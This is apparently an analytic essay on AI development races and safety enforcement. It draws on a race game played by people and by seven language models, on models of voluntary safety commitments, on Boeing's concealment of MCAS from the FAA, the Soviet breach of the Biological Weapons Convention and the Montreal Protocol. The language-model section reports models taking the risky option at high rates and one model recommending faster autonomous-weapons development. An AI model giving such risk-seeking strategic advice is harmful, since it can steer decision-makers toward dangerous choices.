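Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions before they collected data, and neither held. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also expected people's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict how often they played Unsafe. From the second round on, people played Unsafe 56 per cent of the time in both groups, and those who chose the riskier gambles played Unsafe no more often than the others.

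The researchers added the 10 per cent risk group later, and its members played Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. An analysis that adjusted for nationality, age and sex, and for the influence of paired players on each other, found no significant difference between the risk levels. The modest apparent response to lower risk may reflect other differences between the groups. They took part on different dates, and South Africans made up 69 per cent of the 10 per cent risk group but 23 per cent of the 60 per cent risk group.

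The rival's previous move mattered more. If a player had chosen Safe in one round, the odds of that player switching to Unsafe in the next were about 80 per cent higher when the rival had chosen Unsafe. That would raise an even chance of switching to about 65 per cent.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe move by about a third, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to 57 per cent. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first move. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimated effect is reversed, with players who were further behind less likely to choose Unsafe. The average estimate over all situations is also in this direction, but only slightly. This may be partly because people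 who like playing Unsafe get ahead by doing so, which would hide some of the effect of falling behind.

Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their predictions had failed, and they describe the analysis as exploratory. The analysis also can't prove that one player's move caused the next, because both depend on everything that happened earlier in the race. Still, the response to the rival's move is strong, and it fits many earlier experiments in which people reward cooperation and retaliate when others don't cooperate.

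People did not play as the theory predicted. The paper compares four simple strategies: always playing Safe, always playing Unsafe, starting Safe and then copying the rival, and starting Unsafe and then copying the rival. If better strategies reliably spread, players should choose Unsafe nearly all the time at 10 and 60 per cent but hardly ever at 90 per cent. This predicted switch happens partly because losing becomes attractive. A player who starts Safe and then copies an Unsafe rival finishes half a step behind, keeps 16.6 points and faces no risk, while the winner can expect only 11.8. The theory matches people's behaviour only if it assumes so much noise that better strategies spread barely faster than worse ones.

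### Seven language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026), whose co-authors include Fernández Domingos and Han, tested seven language models in this game: two from OpenAI (GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano), three from Google (Gemini 3 Flash, 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash-Lite) and two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5). The paper calls them all "frontier", although five are small, low-cost models. Each model played both companies in 30 races, which gave 60 player records per model to compare with 340 from people.

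Over the first five rounds, people played Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 per cent, Claude Opus 5 33 per cent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 per cent, while the Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent. Most of the models also responded differently to the maximum risk. The table gives the percentage of Unsafe moves over whole races, leaving out the first round for people:

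| Maximum risk | People | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0 | 12.3 | 57.7 | 83.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 60% | 55.8 | 15.1 | 49.6 | 70.8 | 72.3 | 80.1 |
| 90% | 56.4 | 14.5 | 56.7 | 62.6 | 53.9 | 69.9 |

Claude Opus 5 almost always played Unsafe when the risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent. It played Unsafe 33 per cent of the time overall, which suggests that it also played Safe nearly always at 60 per cent. If so, it made the choice that gives two identical players the highest payoff at each level of risk. However, it was playing against a copy of itself, so it never faced a rival with a different strategy.

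GPT-5.4-nano came closest to people's average but did not react to its rival as people did. In Pham and colleagues' statistical model for predicting each next move, the rival's previous move supplied 48 per cent of the predictive weight for people and 7 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. Only Claude Sonnet 5, at 51 per cent, resembled people on this measure. People also varied much more. The researchers sorted the records into eleven common patterns of play, and people's records fell into all eleven, while Claude Opus 5's fell into only two.

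The models' instructions described each company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, whereas people's own appetite for risk had made almost no difference. A company that asks an AI model for help with strategy may therefore get advice that depends heavily on how it words the request. The choice of model can matter too. In a scenario from *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of strategic dilemmas for testing language models, a defence minister asks whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their development. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended speeding up, and Claude Opus 4.5 recommended limits.

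It is unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues checked this in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. Larger models may well do better, but a model can give a valid answer every round without keeping track of the game.

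The team also ran 180 races with three, four or five companies, using only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time as the number of companies rose, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Both models' rates are higher than in the two-player races, but this does not show that more rivals make a model less careful, because adding companies also reduced the earnings from playing Safe. The companies share a fixed income in each round, while a Safe move costs each company 1 point however many there are. Two companies that both play Safe earn 1 point each per round, but five that all play Safe lose 0.2 points each.

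Companies that were behind sometimes took more risks. When the company's executive was not described, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when leading and 33 per cent when last. When the executive was described as bold, it played Unsafe more often when leading (63 per cent) than when last (50 per cent). The researchers think this is probably because companies that often play Unsafe tend to become leaders. Position made little difference for GPT-5.4-nano.

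### Promises that players can refuse to make

Neither people nor language models could promise to play Safe in these races. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds promises to an earlier version of the game. It uses an evolutionary model, in which players in a population tend to copy whoever earns more, to find which strategies become common over time.

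In this version, a company that is always Unsafe moves 1.5 times as fast as a Safe one and has a chance *r* of losing everything. The final prize is so large that the payments in each round hardly matter. Two Unsafe companies finish sooner, so each earns 1.5 × (1 − *r*) times as much per round as it would if both were Safe. This is more than 1 when *r* is below 33 per cent, so the companies are then better off taking the risk.

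Unsafe play spreads well beyond that range because an Unsafe company that meets a Safe one takes the whole prize. Suppose the whole prize is worth 1 per round of a race at normal speed, and a company meets Safe and Unsafe rivals equally often. Playing Safe earns 0.5 against a Safe rival and 0 against an Unsafe one, for a total of 0.5. Playing Unsafe earns 1.5 × (1 − *r*) against a Safe rival and half of that against an Unsafe one, for a total of 2.25 × (1 − *r*). Unsafe play therefore earns more until *r* reaches 78 per cent. When *r* is between 33 and 78 per cent, companies drift into Unsafe play although they would all earn more if they all played Safe.

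Before a race, each company can offer to commit itself to safety. The commitment takes effect only if both agree, and it lowers both companies' payoffs in every round. If a committed company plays Unsafe, either the other company or an outside institution can slow it down. A company that punishes its rival also slows itself, whereas an institution can punish without any loss to the other company. A company that refuses to commit can play Unsafe without being punished.

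Punishment by a rival works well only if it doesn't slow the punisher much. In one of the paper's examples, it takes 1 off the cheat's speed of 1.5 and 0.3 off the punisher's speed of 1. The punisher then moves at 0.7 and the cheat at 0.5, so the cheat loses the race. If punishing also takes 1 off the punisher's speed, the punisher stops while the cheat carries on at 0.5. Some companies in the model then make promises in order to break them.

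Han and colleagues compare voluntary commitments with a blanket rule that punishes every Unsafe move. When the risk is low, commitments do better because companies can refuse them and move fast, whereas an effective blanket rule slows everyone down. Commitments also do better over much of the middle range if punishment is costly or weak. At higher risks, such as 75 or 90 per cent, both arrangements lead to safe behaviour. Companies willing to commit play Unsafe against those that refuse, so the strength of a commitment depends on what competitors do, and refusing does not bring an easy win.

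The main advantage of voluntary commitments in this model is that a regulator doesn't need to know how risky the technology is. But the comparison counts only what the companies earn. At a risk of 20 per cent, two Unsafe companies earn 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 times as much as two Safe ones, so the paper treats a rule that stops them as over-regulation. People outside the companies who would suffer from a failure might reasonably prefer the rule. Cheats are also always caught in the model, and it covers only agreements between two companies. In the earlier version, the range of risks in which companies choose safety without enforcement disappears as more of them join the race.

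Regulation can sometimes serve the same purpose as a mutual promise. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company that builds a general-purpose AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use. Well-chosen minimum standards can make the technology safer and leave both companies better off, because each knows the other has to comply. But a standard below the level of safety they would have reached without it can make the technology less safe, because the company that builds the system may invest less in safety.

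Penalties may also influence people more than the payoffs alone would suggest. *Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas* reports an experiment in which even small fines significantly increased cooperation, although selfish players would still have earned more by not cooperating. One explanation the paper offers is that a fine draws attention to bad behaviour. The compliance condition may therefore overstate the penalty needed to make individuals comply, but a company that calculates its expected fines in advance might not respond the same way.

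### From players to companies

The race experiment shows that people often respond to a rival's risky move with one of their own, even when the prize is £2 and they will never meet the rival. Executives may have the same impulse. But everyone in the experiment had a competitor, so it can't show how much less risk people would have taken without one.

It is also hard to know whether larger stakes would make people more or less careful. The players could lose only a bonus of a few pounds, while a setback can bankrupt a company and end its executives' careers, which is a reason for more care. But the prize for winning is larger too, which is a reason to take more risk. The players decided alone, with at most two minutes for each move, whereas a company's decision to skip a safety test may involve lawyers, a board and staff who threaten to resign.

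Richer games can include more of this, but with much less experimental control. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws lessons from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which participants explore possible futures for AI. Its evidence comes from structured interviews with the game's three senior facilitators, so it is more useful for suggesting how a race might unfold than for measuring what causes people to take risks.

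The players were anonymous and raced once, so an Unsafe move could not damage their reputation or cost them future customers. No regulator or court could punish them either. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), language models played regulators, developers and users. When users' trust was conditional, the developers and regulators tended to become less cooperative, which suggests that the threat of losing users may not keep companies honest. However, real customers may react differently from language models following prompts.

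In other respects the experiment may make safety look easier than it is. Players could see every move their rival made, which AI companies often can't. A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, so a player could stay safe by falling behind. That would not work in a catastrophe that affected everyone. However, the single large prize may exaggerate the pressure to race. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that several advanced AI systems could coexist in the market, and that most race models ignore this possibility.

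The players could not make safety commitments, which is the biggest gap for studying them. An experiment could let some pairs sign an agreement before the race, then vary the penalty for breaking it and the chance that the rival finds out. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest testing commitments, monitoring and liability in future versions of the game.

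## Boeing's 737 MAX

Unlike the players in the race experiment, Boeing had a legal duty not to deceive its regulator about its new 737 MAX aircraft. It broke that duty while trying to catch up with its European rival, Airbus, and lost far more than it seems to have gained.

The fullest account is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation. The staff wanted Congress to tighten oversight, but much of their evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and minutes.

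### An update instead of a new aircraft

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines that promised up to 15 per cent better fuel efficiency. Boeing was considering an all-new aircraft for the end of the decade, and in January 2011 the head of its airliner division told staff that he saw no compelling business case for putting new engines on the 737. That spring the chief executive of American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, reportedly phoned Boeing to say that the airline was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus.

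One analyst estimated that a new aircraft would cost about $10 billion and new engines for the 737 about $3 billion. Boeing chose the new engines, and by August 2011 five airlines had committed to buying 496 of the updated aircraft. Boeing had more than 3,600 orders when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, approved the aircraft in March 2017. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated the profit at $12 million to $15 million per aircraft.

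A major selling point of the MAX was that pilots of the previous 737 could switch to it after a short computer course. The FAA ranks this training from level A, which can be as little as reading a bulletin, to level E, which takes place in a full flight simulator or a real aircraft. Boeing made level B, which needs no simulator, a design objective. In December 2011 it promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement would have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million, and it might have lost other sales too. In 2015 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 warned colleagues that simulator training would be "unrecoverable" for some customers, because there were too few simulators.

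### What MCAS did and what the FAA knew

The new engines were too large to fit under the 737's low wings, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up. In some manoeuvres this made the nose tend to rise, which can lead to a stall, in which the wings lose lift. Boeing addressed this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). A sensor measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. If the angle was too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a small adjustable wing at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

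Each aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight, and could do so repeatedly. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA about this test, and no rule required it to.

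In 2013 a group of Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. According to the minutes, presenting it as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". The group decided to use the name only inside the company and to describe the software to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, an existing part of the flight controls.

In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a redesign that made MCAS more powerful, letting it move the stabiliser further at low speeds. Hours later, the chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, arguing that it operated only far outside normal flight. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

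Boeing told the committee in September 2020 that it had not hidden MCAS, because its employees had repeatedly mentioned the system to the FAA by name. An international panel of aviation regulators agreed that the FAA knew of MCAS, but found that the information had gone in fragments to separate groups. The FAA could also know that the software existed without knowing that it had become more powerful. In January 2021 Boeing admitted to one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States. According to the Department of Justice's *Boeing Charged with 737 Max Fraud Conspiracy* (2021), the victim was the FAA group that evaluated the aircraft for pilot training. NPR's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 Billion Over 737 Max Fraud* (2021) quotes a senior official as saying that employees had chosen "the path of profit over candor".

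Boeing also failed to disclose a fault in an alert that should have warned pilots when the two sensors disagreed. The alert was part of the approved design, so it had to work on every aircraft. In August 2017 Boeing discovered that it did not work on most of the fleet. The company planned to fix it in 2020 but did not tell the FAA or the airlines. By the time of the first crash, it had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault.

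### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The FAA authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to check designs on the FAA's behalf. These employees have a conflict of interest, as do AI companies that assess their own models. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. An FAA office with 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, oversaw about 1,500 Boeing representatives.

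These representatives used to deal directly with a contact at the FAA. In 2009, the FAA fully introduced a programme that put Boeing managers in between, partly to reduce the number of enquiries its experts received. One engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that representatives used to know they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39 per cent of the representatives who replied said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

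In 2015 one of the representatives asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016 one raised concerns about faulty sensor readings and about whether pilots could cope if MCAS kept activating. At least four knew about the ten-second test. The committee found no evidence that any of this reached the FAA. Delegation therefore made the FAA less likely to learn of a problem that people inside Boeing had already found, because they had no duty to report it and some reason to fear doing so.

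Delegating certification work to manufacturers isn't always a bad idea. The FAA had done it for more than 50 years, regulators in other countries do it too, and US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. But the international panel observed that the FAA had let Boeing accept about 40 per cent of the MAX's certification plans from the start, which did not appear to be common practice with other manufacturers. The FAA may have delegated more to Boeing than it could supervise.

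### Two crashes and their cost

On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. According to the House committee's summary of the Indonesian accident report, a newly fitted sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. In December the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

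Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. Ethiopia's interim accident report describes another false reading, after which MCAS activated four times. The two crashes killed 346 people. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

Boeing's January 2021 settlement came to just over $2.5 billion. According to NewsNation's *Boeing agrees to $2.5B settlement to resolve US criminal probe*, this included a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the victims' families. Boeing did not have to plead guilty, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company kept to the terms.

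In 2024 the Justice Department decided that Boeing had violated the agreement, and the company said it would plead guilty (Fortune, 2024). The plea never took effect. The following May, the department agreed to drop the charge if Boeing paid and invested more than $1.1 billion, including an additional $445 million for the families (Fortune, 2025). A judge disagreed with the government's decision to drop the charge but granted its request to dismiss the case that November (Wicho, 2025).

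Civil cases have continued. In August 2026, a Chicago jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations employee who died in the Ethiopian crash, according to CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family* (2026). Finn (2026) reports in *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* that the employee's widow heard Boeing accept full responsibility for the crash in open court.

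In January 2020, Boeing estimated the total cost of the crashes at nearly $19 billion. The final figure is probably higher because the US grounding lasted another ten months, although the estimate may already include some of the compensation that Boeing later paid to airlines under the settlement.

### Whether concealment could have paid

If Boeing's only gain from concealment was avoiding the Southwest discount, that gain was at most $391 million, at $1 million per aircraft. Concealment would then have been worthwhile only if the chance of a $19 billion loss was below about 2 per cent. The gain may well have been larger. If simulator training had lost Boeing a tenth of its 3,600 orders, the lost profit would have been $4.3 billion to $5.4 billion, and concealment would have been worthwhile at any risk below about 25 per cent.

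But nearly all of the $19 billion came from the crashes and the grounding. If the FAA had discovered the concealment before anyone died, it would probably have required simulator training, as it would have if Boeing had been honest, and perhaps imposed a fine. FAA fines were small. In 2015 Boeing settled 13 FAA enforcement cases and investigations for $12 million, with up to $24 million more to pay if it failed to improve. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that Boeing had missed some of its obligations and that the FAA had not demanded the extra money.

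Even the criminal penalty of 2021 was smaller than the discount on all 391 aircraft. If Southwest had bought only the 200 it had firmly ordered, the penalty would have exceeded the gain, but it would have deterred Boeing only if the chance of paying it was above 82 per cent. Boeing had a strong financial reason to prevent a crash, but it had little reason to fear that the FAA would catch it hiding something, so the compliance condition failed for any breach that did not end in disaster.

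### Managers, short horizons and underestimated risk

Boeing's managers had different incentives from Boeing itself, and none of them could personally have lost anything close to $19 billion. The chief project engineer received restricted stock options after the MAX's first flight in 2016 for keeping to the schedule. That September the company gave its technical pilots an award for their work on the level B training. A year later the chief technical pilot boasted to a colleague of saving Boeing "a sick amount of $$$$" by talking airlines out of simulator training. The chief project engineer and the programme's general manager had both moved to other jobs by the time of the first crash.

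The Justice Department also traced the concealment to particular people. According to PubKGroup's summary of the 2021 agreement, the department concluded that the misconduct was not pervasive and so did not require an independent monitor. This seems too generous to the company, because senior managers had made level B training an official goal and the awards went to people who helped reach it.

Short-term thinking by the company as a whole explains less. The economist William Lazonick points out that Boeing spent $43.1 billion on share buybacks between 2013 and 2019, plus $17.4 billion on dividends, and suggests that this may have left too little money for testing and safety analysis. But the second crash came only three years after the MCAS redesign. A company that discounts the future by 10 per cent a year would still count a $19 billion loss three years away as about $14 billion today,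 so impatience on that scale can't explain why Boeing took the risk.

More likely, the people in charge did not see how large the risk was. The chief project engineer told the House committee that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS relied on a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond. When an engineer asked in 2016 whether repeated activation was a safety issue, a colleague replied that he didn't think so. Even after the Lion Air crash, Boeing asked the FAA to require only level A training on MCAS. By then it was obvious that another crash would be ruinous, so the request makes little sense unless Boeing thought one was very unlikely.

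Managers' incentives may have contributed to this ignorance. Engineers who wanted to draw attention to MCAS were working against a training goal their superiors cared about, so bad news was less likely to reach anyone who could weigh that goal against the harm of a crash.

### Engineering error, weak oversight and competition

The crashes can also be explained mostly without competition. Every MAX already had a second sensor, so relying on one can't have saved much on hardware. Boeing assumed pilots would react quickly to a fault in a system most of them had never heard of, which was a mistake whether or not Airbus had a rival aircraft. The international panel found that FAA rules let the agency assess changes to an old design one by one, without properly checking how they worked together. The panel also thought FAA engineers would probably have identified the danger if they had fully understood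 MCAS.

The Boeing 787 lends some support to this view. It was an all-new aircraft, yet regulators grounded it in 2013 after battery fires. US accident investigators found faulty safety assumptions at Boeing and inadequate FAA oversight, much as the House committee later did with the MAX.

Competition matters more in explaining how Boeing handled warnings. In 2013 managers rejected an engineer's proposal for an extra airspeed indicator because of its cost and because it might have led to simulator training. Boeing had the same motive for playing down MCAS. Engineering error made the software dangerous, and weak oversight let it through, but the race with Airbus gave Boeing a reason to discourage the scrutiny that might have caught the error.

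Still, competition did not force Boeing to deceive the FAA. By Moody's figure for average profit per aircraft, a $1 million discount would have left Boeing with more than 90 per cent of its profit on each plane sold to Southwest. Telling the FAA everything would have been expensive, particularly if other airlines had cancelled orders, but Boeing could probably have afforded it.

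## The Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol

Boeing answered to a regulator that could have fined it. Governments that sign a treaty have no authority above them, so the treaty has to give them their own reasons to comply. The Biological Weapons Convention gave the Soviet Union few such reasons, and the Soviet government violated it from the day it took effect. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, made staying out more expensive than joining. Every country eventually joined, and serious violations have been rare.

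### A ban without inspections

In November 1969 the United States announced the end of its offensive biological weapons programme. Britain, which had also given up such weapons, proposed a treaty to ban them. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. Countries signed the convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. It bans the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition, retention and transfer of biological weapons.

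*The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) points out that the two superpowers removed a ban on research and on-site inspections from the British draft. The Soviet Union had long regarded foreign inspections as espionage. The United States had already given up its biological weapons and could rely on nuclear weapons for deterrence, so it had less reason to insist on inspections. Inspections would also have been difficult, because a vaccine factory can look much like a weapons factory. Under the final text, a country that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

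At the end of 1971, a few months before the Biological Weapons Convention was signed, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of a biological weapons programme that dated from 1928. The ministries of defence, agriculture and health each ran part of it, and a new organisation, Biopreparat, made up the fourth part. CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, describes Biopreparat as only ostensibly civilian. Together, the four parts had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of a 2012 history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, counts 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff in the whole programme, which lasted 65 years.

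In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government suspected a breach of the convention, but it had no right to send inspectors. The American biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues did not visit the city until the 1990s, when they established that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the facility.

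### The penalty for getting caught

The decisive evidence came from a defector rather than an inspection. In October 1989, more than 14 years after the convention took effect, the director of a major Soviet weapons laboratory defected to Britain. In March 1990, the United States and Britain jointly asked the Soviet government to end the programme. According to Leitenberg, senior American and British officials raised the matter as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, knew about the programme but repeatedly denied that it existed.

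The Soviet Union faced little punishment after its biological weapons programme was exposed. Western governments were negotiating with Gorbachev over German reunification and nuclear arms, which probably made them reluctant to penalise him. In 1992 his successor, Boris Yeltsin, publicly admitted under American pressure that the programme had existed and continued until March of that year. That September Russia agreed to open its military facilities to visitors, but its negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996. The three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014. Biopreparat's sites did open, after the United States and the European Union paid to convert them to civilian work.

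The expected penalty was therefore low because detection was unlikely and because the countries that detected the breach did little about it. The Soviet Union's gain is less clear. Leitenberg asks what its leaders meant to use the weapons for, and against whom. The weapons may have added little military value for a country with thousands of nuclear warheads. But even a small or doubtful gain is enough to make a breach worthwhile when the expected penalty is close to zero.

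The people who ran the programme also had more to lose from closing it than their country did. Military officials habitually lied about it to Gorbachev and other leaders. The officers in charge advised Yeltsin to continue the programme, and they kept their posts even though he promised to dismiss them. As at Boeing, the people who kept violating the treaty would have borne only a small part of any penalty.

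### Suspicion of the other side

Some Soviet officials may have believed that the Americans were cheating too. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed false information about American weapons research to Soviet intelligence. After the United States ended its programme in 1969, a double agent told Soviet intelligence that it was secretly continuing. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

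Historians disagree about how much the deception mattered. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas as writing that it may have led to a massive expansion of the Soviet anthrax programme. Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises the same book, suggests that it may have reinforced an existing belief that the American programme had never ended. But in 2014 Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the convention. The Soviet leadership papers he cites don't mention the deception, but they date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision.

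Both accounts could be right if the false messages affected the size of the anthrax programme but not the decision to keep one. The programme was more than 40 years old by 1971, so the deception can hardly explain why the programme existed.

Without inspections, the Soviet Union, like the two rival developers in the table, could expect to gain from a breach whatever it believed about the Americans. Inspections would have raised the expected penalty and let Soviet officials verify that the American programme had ended. Soviet intelligence never located a secret American programme, but this may not have reassured officials who knew how well they had hidden their own.

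Negotiators tried from 1995 to add declarations and inspections to the convention. In July 2001 the United States rejected their draft protocol, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The objection has some force, because visits to declared sites burden honest members and may never reach a secret site, so the protocol could have punished compliance. However, even a modest chance of detection can deter a breach if the penalty is ten times the gain. The lack of a reliable penalty was as much a weakness of the draft as the risk that inspectors might miss something.

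### How the Montreal Protocol rewarded membership

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer. Every country benefits when others stop using CFCs, even if it keeps using them, so each has a reason to let the others act alone. Production can also move from countries that restrict the chemicals to countries that don't, a problem economists call leakage.

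In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008), the economist Scott Barrett compares the Montreal Protocol with less successful treaties. He argues that an environmental treaty must attract broad participation, make members comply, and require them to change their behaviour substantially. Meeting only one or two of these conditions is easy. The 1992 UN climate convention had almost universal membership and perfect compliance, but it did not oblige anyone to cut emissions. The Kyoto Protocol required some countries to cut theirs. After the United States refused to ratify it, Canada and Japan demanded easier terms before they would join. Even with those terms, Canada's emissions in 2005 were about 30 per cent above its target.

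Barrett is also sceptical of promises that depend on what others do. In 1992 the European Community offered to adopt a tax on carbon and energy if other rich countries did the same. They refused, and the Community dropped the tax. Before the Kyoto negotiations, Europe offered to cut emissions by 15 per cent on similar terms and eventually settled for 8 per cent. A conditional offer protects a country from acting alone, but it gives others little reason to accept.

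Barrett's *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Policy Exchange, 2009) describes how the Montreal Protocol combined trade restrictions and payments to give countries reasons to join. The protocol bans trade between members and non-members in CFCs and in products that contain them. Negotiators also considered extending the ban to goods made with CFCs, but experts found this impracticable. According to Barrett, members never had to carry out their threat to restrict trade. Other countries believed the threat because members were worried about leakage and so had their own reasons to carry it out.

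A 1990 amendment set up a fund through which rich countries cover the extra costs that poorer members incur by complying. By 2009 they had contributed more than $2.5 billion. The fund pays agreed costs, whereas the HFC-23 credits paid factories many times what it cost them to destroy the gas. Poorer countries also had easier limits at first, but eventually had to meet the same limits as everyone else. With the payments, joining left them no worse off than if there had been no treaty, and the trade ban made staying out worse than joining.

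India planned to expand its production of CFCs and at first refused to join the Montreal Protocol. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports that India joined in 1992, when its potential export market was shrinking and members had promised to help pay for the switch away from CFCs. Because both incentives were present, India's decision doesn't show which mattered more.

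The protocol also could not take effect until at least eleven countries, together responsible for two-thirds of global consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it. The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* notes that only 46 countries joined initially, but they included all the major producers. Membership became universal in 2009.

### A trade penalty that grows with membership

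*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) uses a simple game to show how a trade penalty and an entry threshold work together. Five identical countries each decide whether to cut pollution. A country that cuts pollution gives all five, including itself, a benefit of 2. A country that doesn't saves 5. Free trade with each of the other four countries is worth 3, or 12 in total.

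If trade doesn't depend on pollution, a country always gets 3 more by refusing to make the cut. All five therefore refuse and get 17 each, 5 from the saving and 12 from trade. If they all made the cut, they would get 22 each, 10 from cleaner air and 12 from trade.

Now suppose the countries that cut pollution form a treaty. They trade freely with each other but impose tariffs on outsiders, who retaliate, and the tariffs wipe out the gains from trade between the two groups. If *k* other countries have joined, a country that joins gets 2(*k* + 1) from cleaner air and 3*k* from trade, for a total of 2 + 5*k*. A country that stays out saves 5 by not cutting, and gets 2*k* from the others' cuts and 3(4 − *k*) from trade with other outsiders, for a total of 17 − *k*.

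| Other countries in the treaty | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 17 |
| 1 | 7 | 16 |
| 2 | 12 | 15 |
| 3 | 17 | 14 |
| 4 | 22 | 13 |

A country does better by staying out of the treaty if no more than two others have joined, and by joining if three or more have. Each new member gives a country outside the treaty cleaner air worth 2 but takes away trade worth 3, while a country inside gains 5.

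In equilibrium, either every country joins or none does. A country that joins first gets only 2 unless others follow. An entry threshold removes this risk. If the treaty takes effect only when three countries have signed, the first to sign has no obligations yet and still gets 17. Once there are three members, the other two do better by joining, and all five end up with 22.

Barrett and Dannenberg tested the game on students at two German universities, with 20 groups of five in each version. When any one player could impose the trade link on the whole group, 19 groups tried it, and four of them failed to coordinate. When the link needed three votes and those who voted for it had to make the cut, 19 groups again tried it, and almost all succeeded.

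The threshold mattered more when trade was worth only 1 per partner, so that joining paid only if all four others had joined. Every group tried the link when one player could impose it, but fewer than half coordinated successfully. When the link needed four votes, three-quarters of the groups adopted it, and those groups coordinated successfully. Requiring a majority made groups slower to adopt the link but much less likely to end up in a trade war.

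### The CFC-11 violation

Players in this game could see whether the others had made the reduction, but members of the Montreal Protocol may not notice when somebody secretly makes a banned chemical. Production of CFC-11, once widely used to make insulating foam, was supposed to end everywhere by 2010, but from 2013 the chemical's concentration in the air fell more slowly than scientists expected.

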